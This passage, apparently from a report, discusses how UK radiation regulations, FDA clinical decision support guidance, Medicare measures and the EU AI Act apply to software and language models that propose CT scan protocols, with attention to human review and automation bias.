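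If the practitioner cannot authorise each scan, an operator may do so under guidelines the practitioner has written, and many British radiographers already vet CT requests. A model could therefore propose the protocol while a radiographer authorises the scan. A legal problem arises if nobody considers the individual patient. Justification and protocol choice often happen in the same step, so a hospital that automates the protocol could easily automate the justification by accident.

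Optimisation means keeping the dose as low as reasonably practicable for the purpose of the scan. The practitioner and the operator share this duty according to their part in it. A radiographer who runs a three-phase urogram just to check for a urinary stone therefore cannot rely entirely on the software having chosen it.

Since October 2024, the Regulations have included software in their definition of equipment. The employer must also record and analyse unintended exposures, meaning those that differ significantly from the exposure intended for the purpose, and have a procedure for telling the patient about clinically significant ones. These rules depend on someone having intended a particular exposure. If a model chose a needless urogram and no person reviewed the choice, it is unclear whose intention an inspector should compare the exposure with.

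EU countries have similar laws because they must all apply the EU's 2013 directive on radiation safety, which also shaped the British rules. Irish regulations, for example, define a practitioner's "clinical responsibility" to include justification and optimisation.

### American rules on decision-support software

In the United States, the main federal question is whether a protocol program is a medical device, which the FDA regulates. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions. The FDA's guidance, published on January 6, 2026 and reissued with a small correction on January 29, explains how the agency interprets them. The guidance is not binding and does not discuss protocol assignment, so the right-hand column is an interpretation of how the conditions would probably apply.

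| Condition for exemption | A program that proposes protocols |
|---|---|
| The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images or signals | Probably meets this if it reads only text, but a program that operates the scanner may not |
| It displays or analyses medical information | Meets this, since it uses requests, notes and single test results |
| It supports a health professional's decision without directing it | Meets this more clearly if it offers a ranked list than if it names one protocol |
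| The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation | Meets this only if it shows its reasons, and someone has time to consider them |

The guidance gives a prioritised list of diagnostic tests as an example of exempt software. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for a program that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. This policy may cover many routine scans, but several protocols could suit the flank-pain patient. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes similar leeway for programs that draft a summary and a diagnostic recommendation from a radiologist's written findings.

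Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained for the FDA in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency still considers whether a decision is time-critical under the fourth condition, but no longer under the third. Software for urgent decisions therefore fails the fourth condition, because the user is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. A protocol program for suspected strokes would probably be a device, and so would one that assigned protocols without review. The FDA counts technologists as health professionals, so the reviewer would not have to be a radiologist.

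The FDA also recommends that exempt software show the user what information is missing. For the flank-pain request, the program would display a notice that it had no record of temperature, kidney function or allergies, which might prompt the radiologist to look for them.

A 2014 law would have required doctors to consult appropriateness software before ordering advanced imaging for patients covered by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, but Medicare paused the programme and withdrew its regulations from January 2024. From 2025, hospitals could report to Medicare a quality measure that counts adult CT scans with too high a dose, or too grainy an image, for the type of scan. The measure groups scans partly by clinical question, so it could reveal a model that chose too many multi-phase protocols even if each phase had normal settings.

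### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes between the provider of an AI system, which develops it, and the deployer, which uses it. Bonn's compliance department decided that the hospital was a deployer of its language model, so the hospital concentrated on human oversight, telling staff which content came from AI, and training, including a course that employees must pass before they can log in. The hospital approved the service only for helping staff with text, not for making clinical decisions autonomously, so assigning protocols without review would fall outside the approved use.

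A hospital that built its own protocol program and put it into service might count as a provider and so have heavier duties. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale or use. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. The Tokyo results suggest testing reviewers by inserting known wrong proposals into their list and counting how many they catch.
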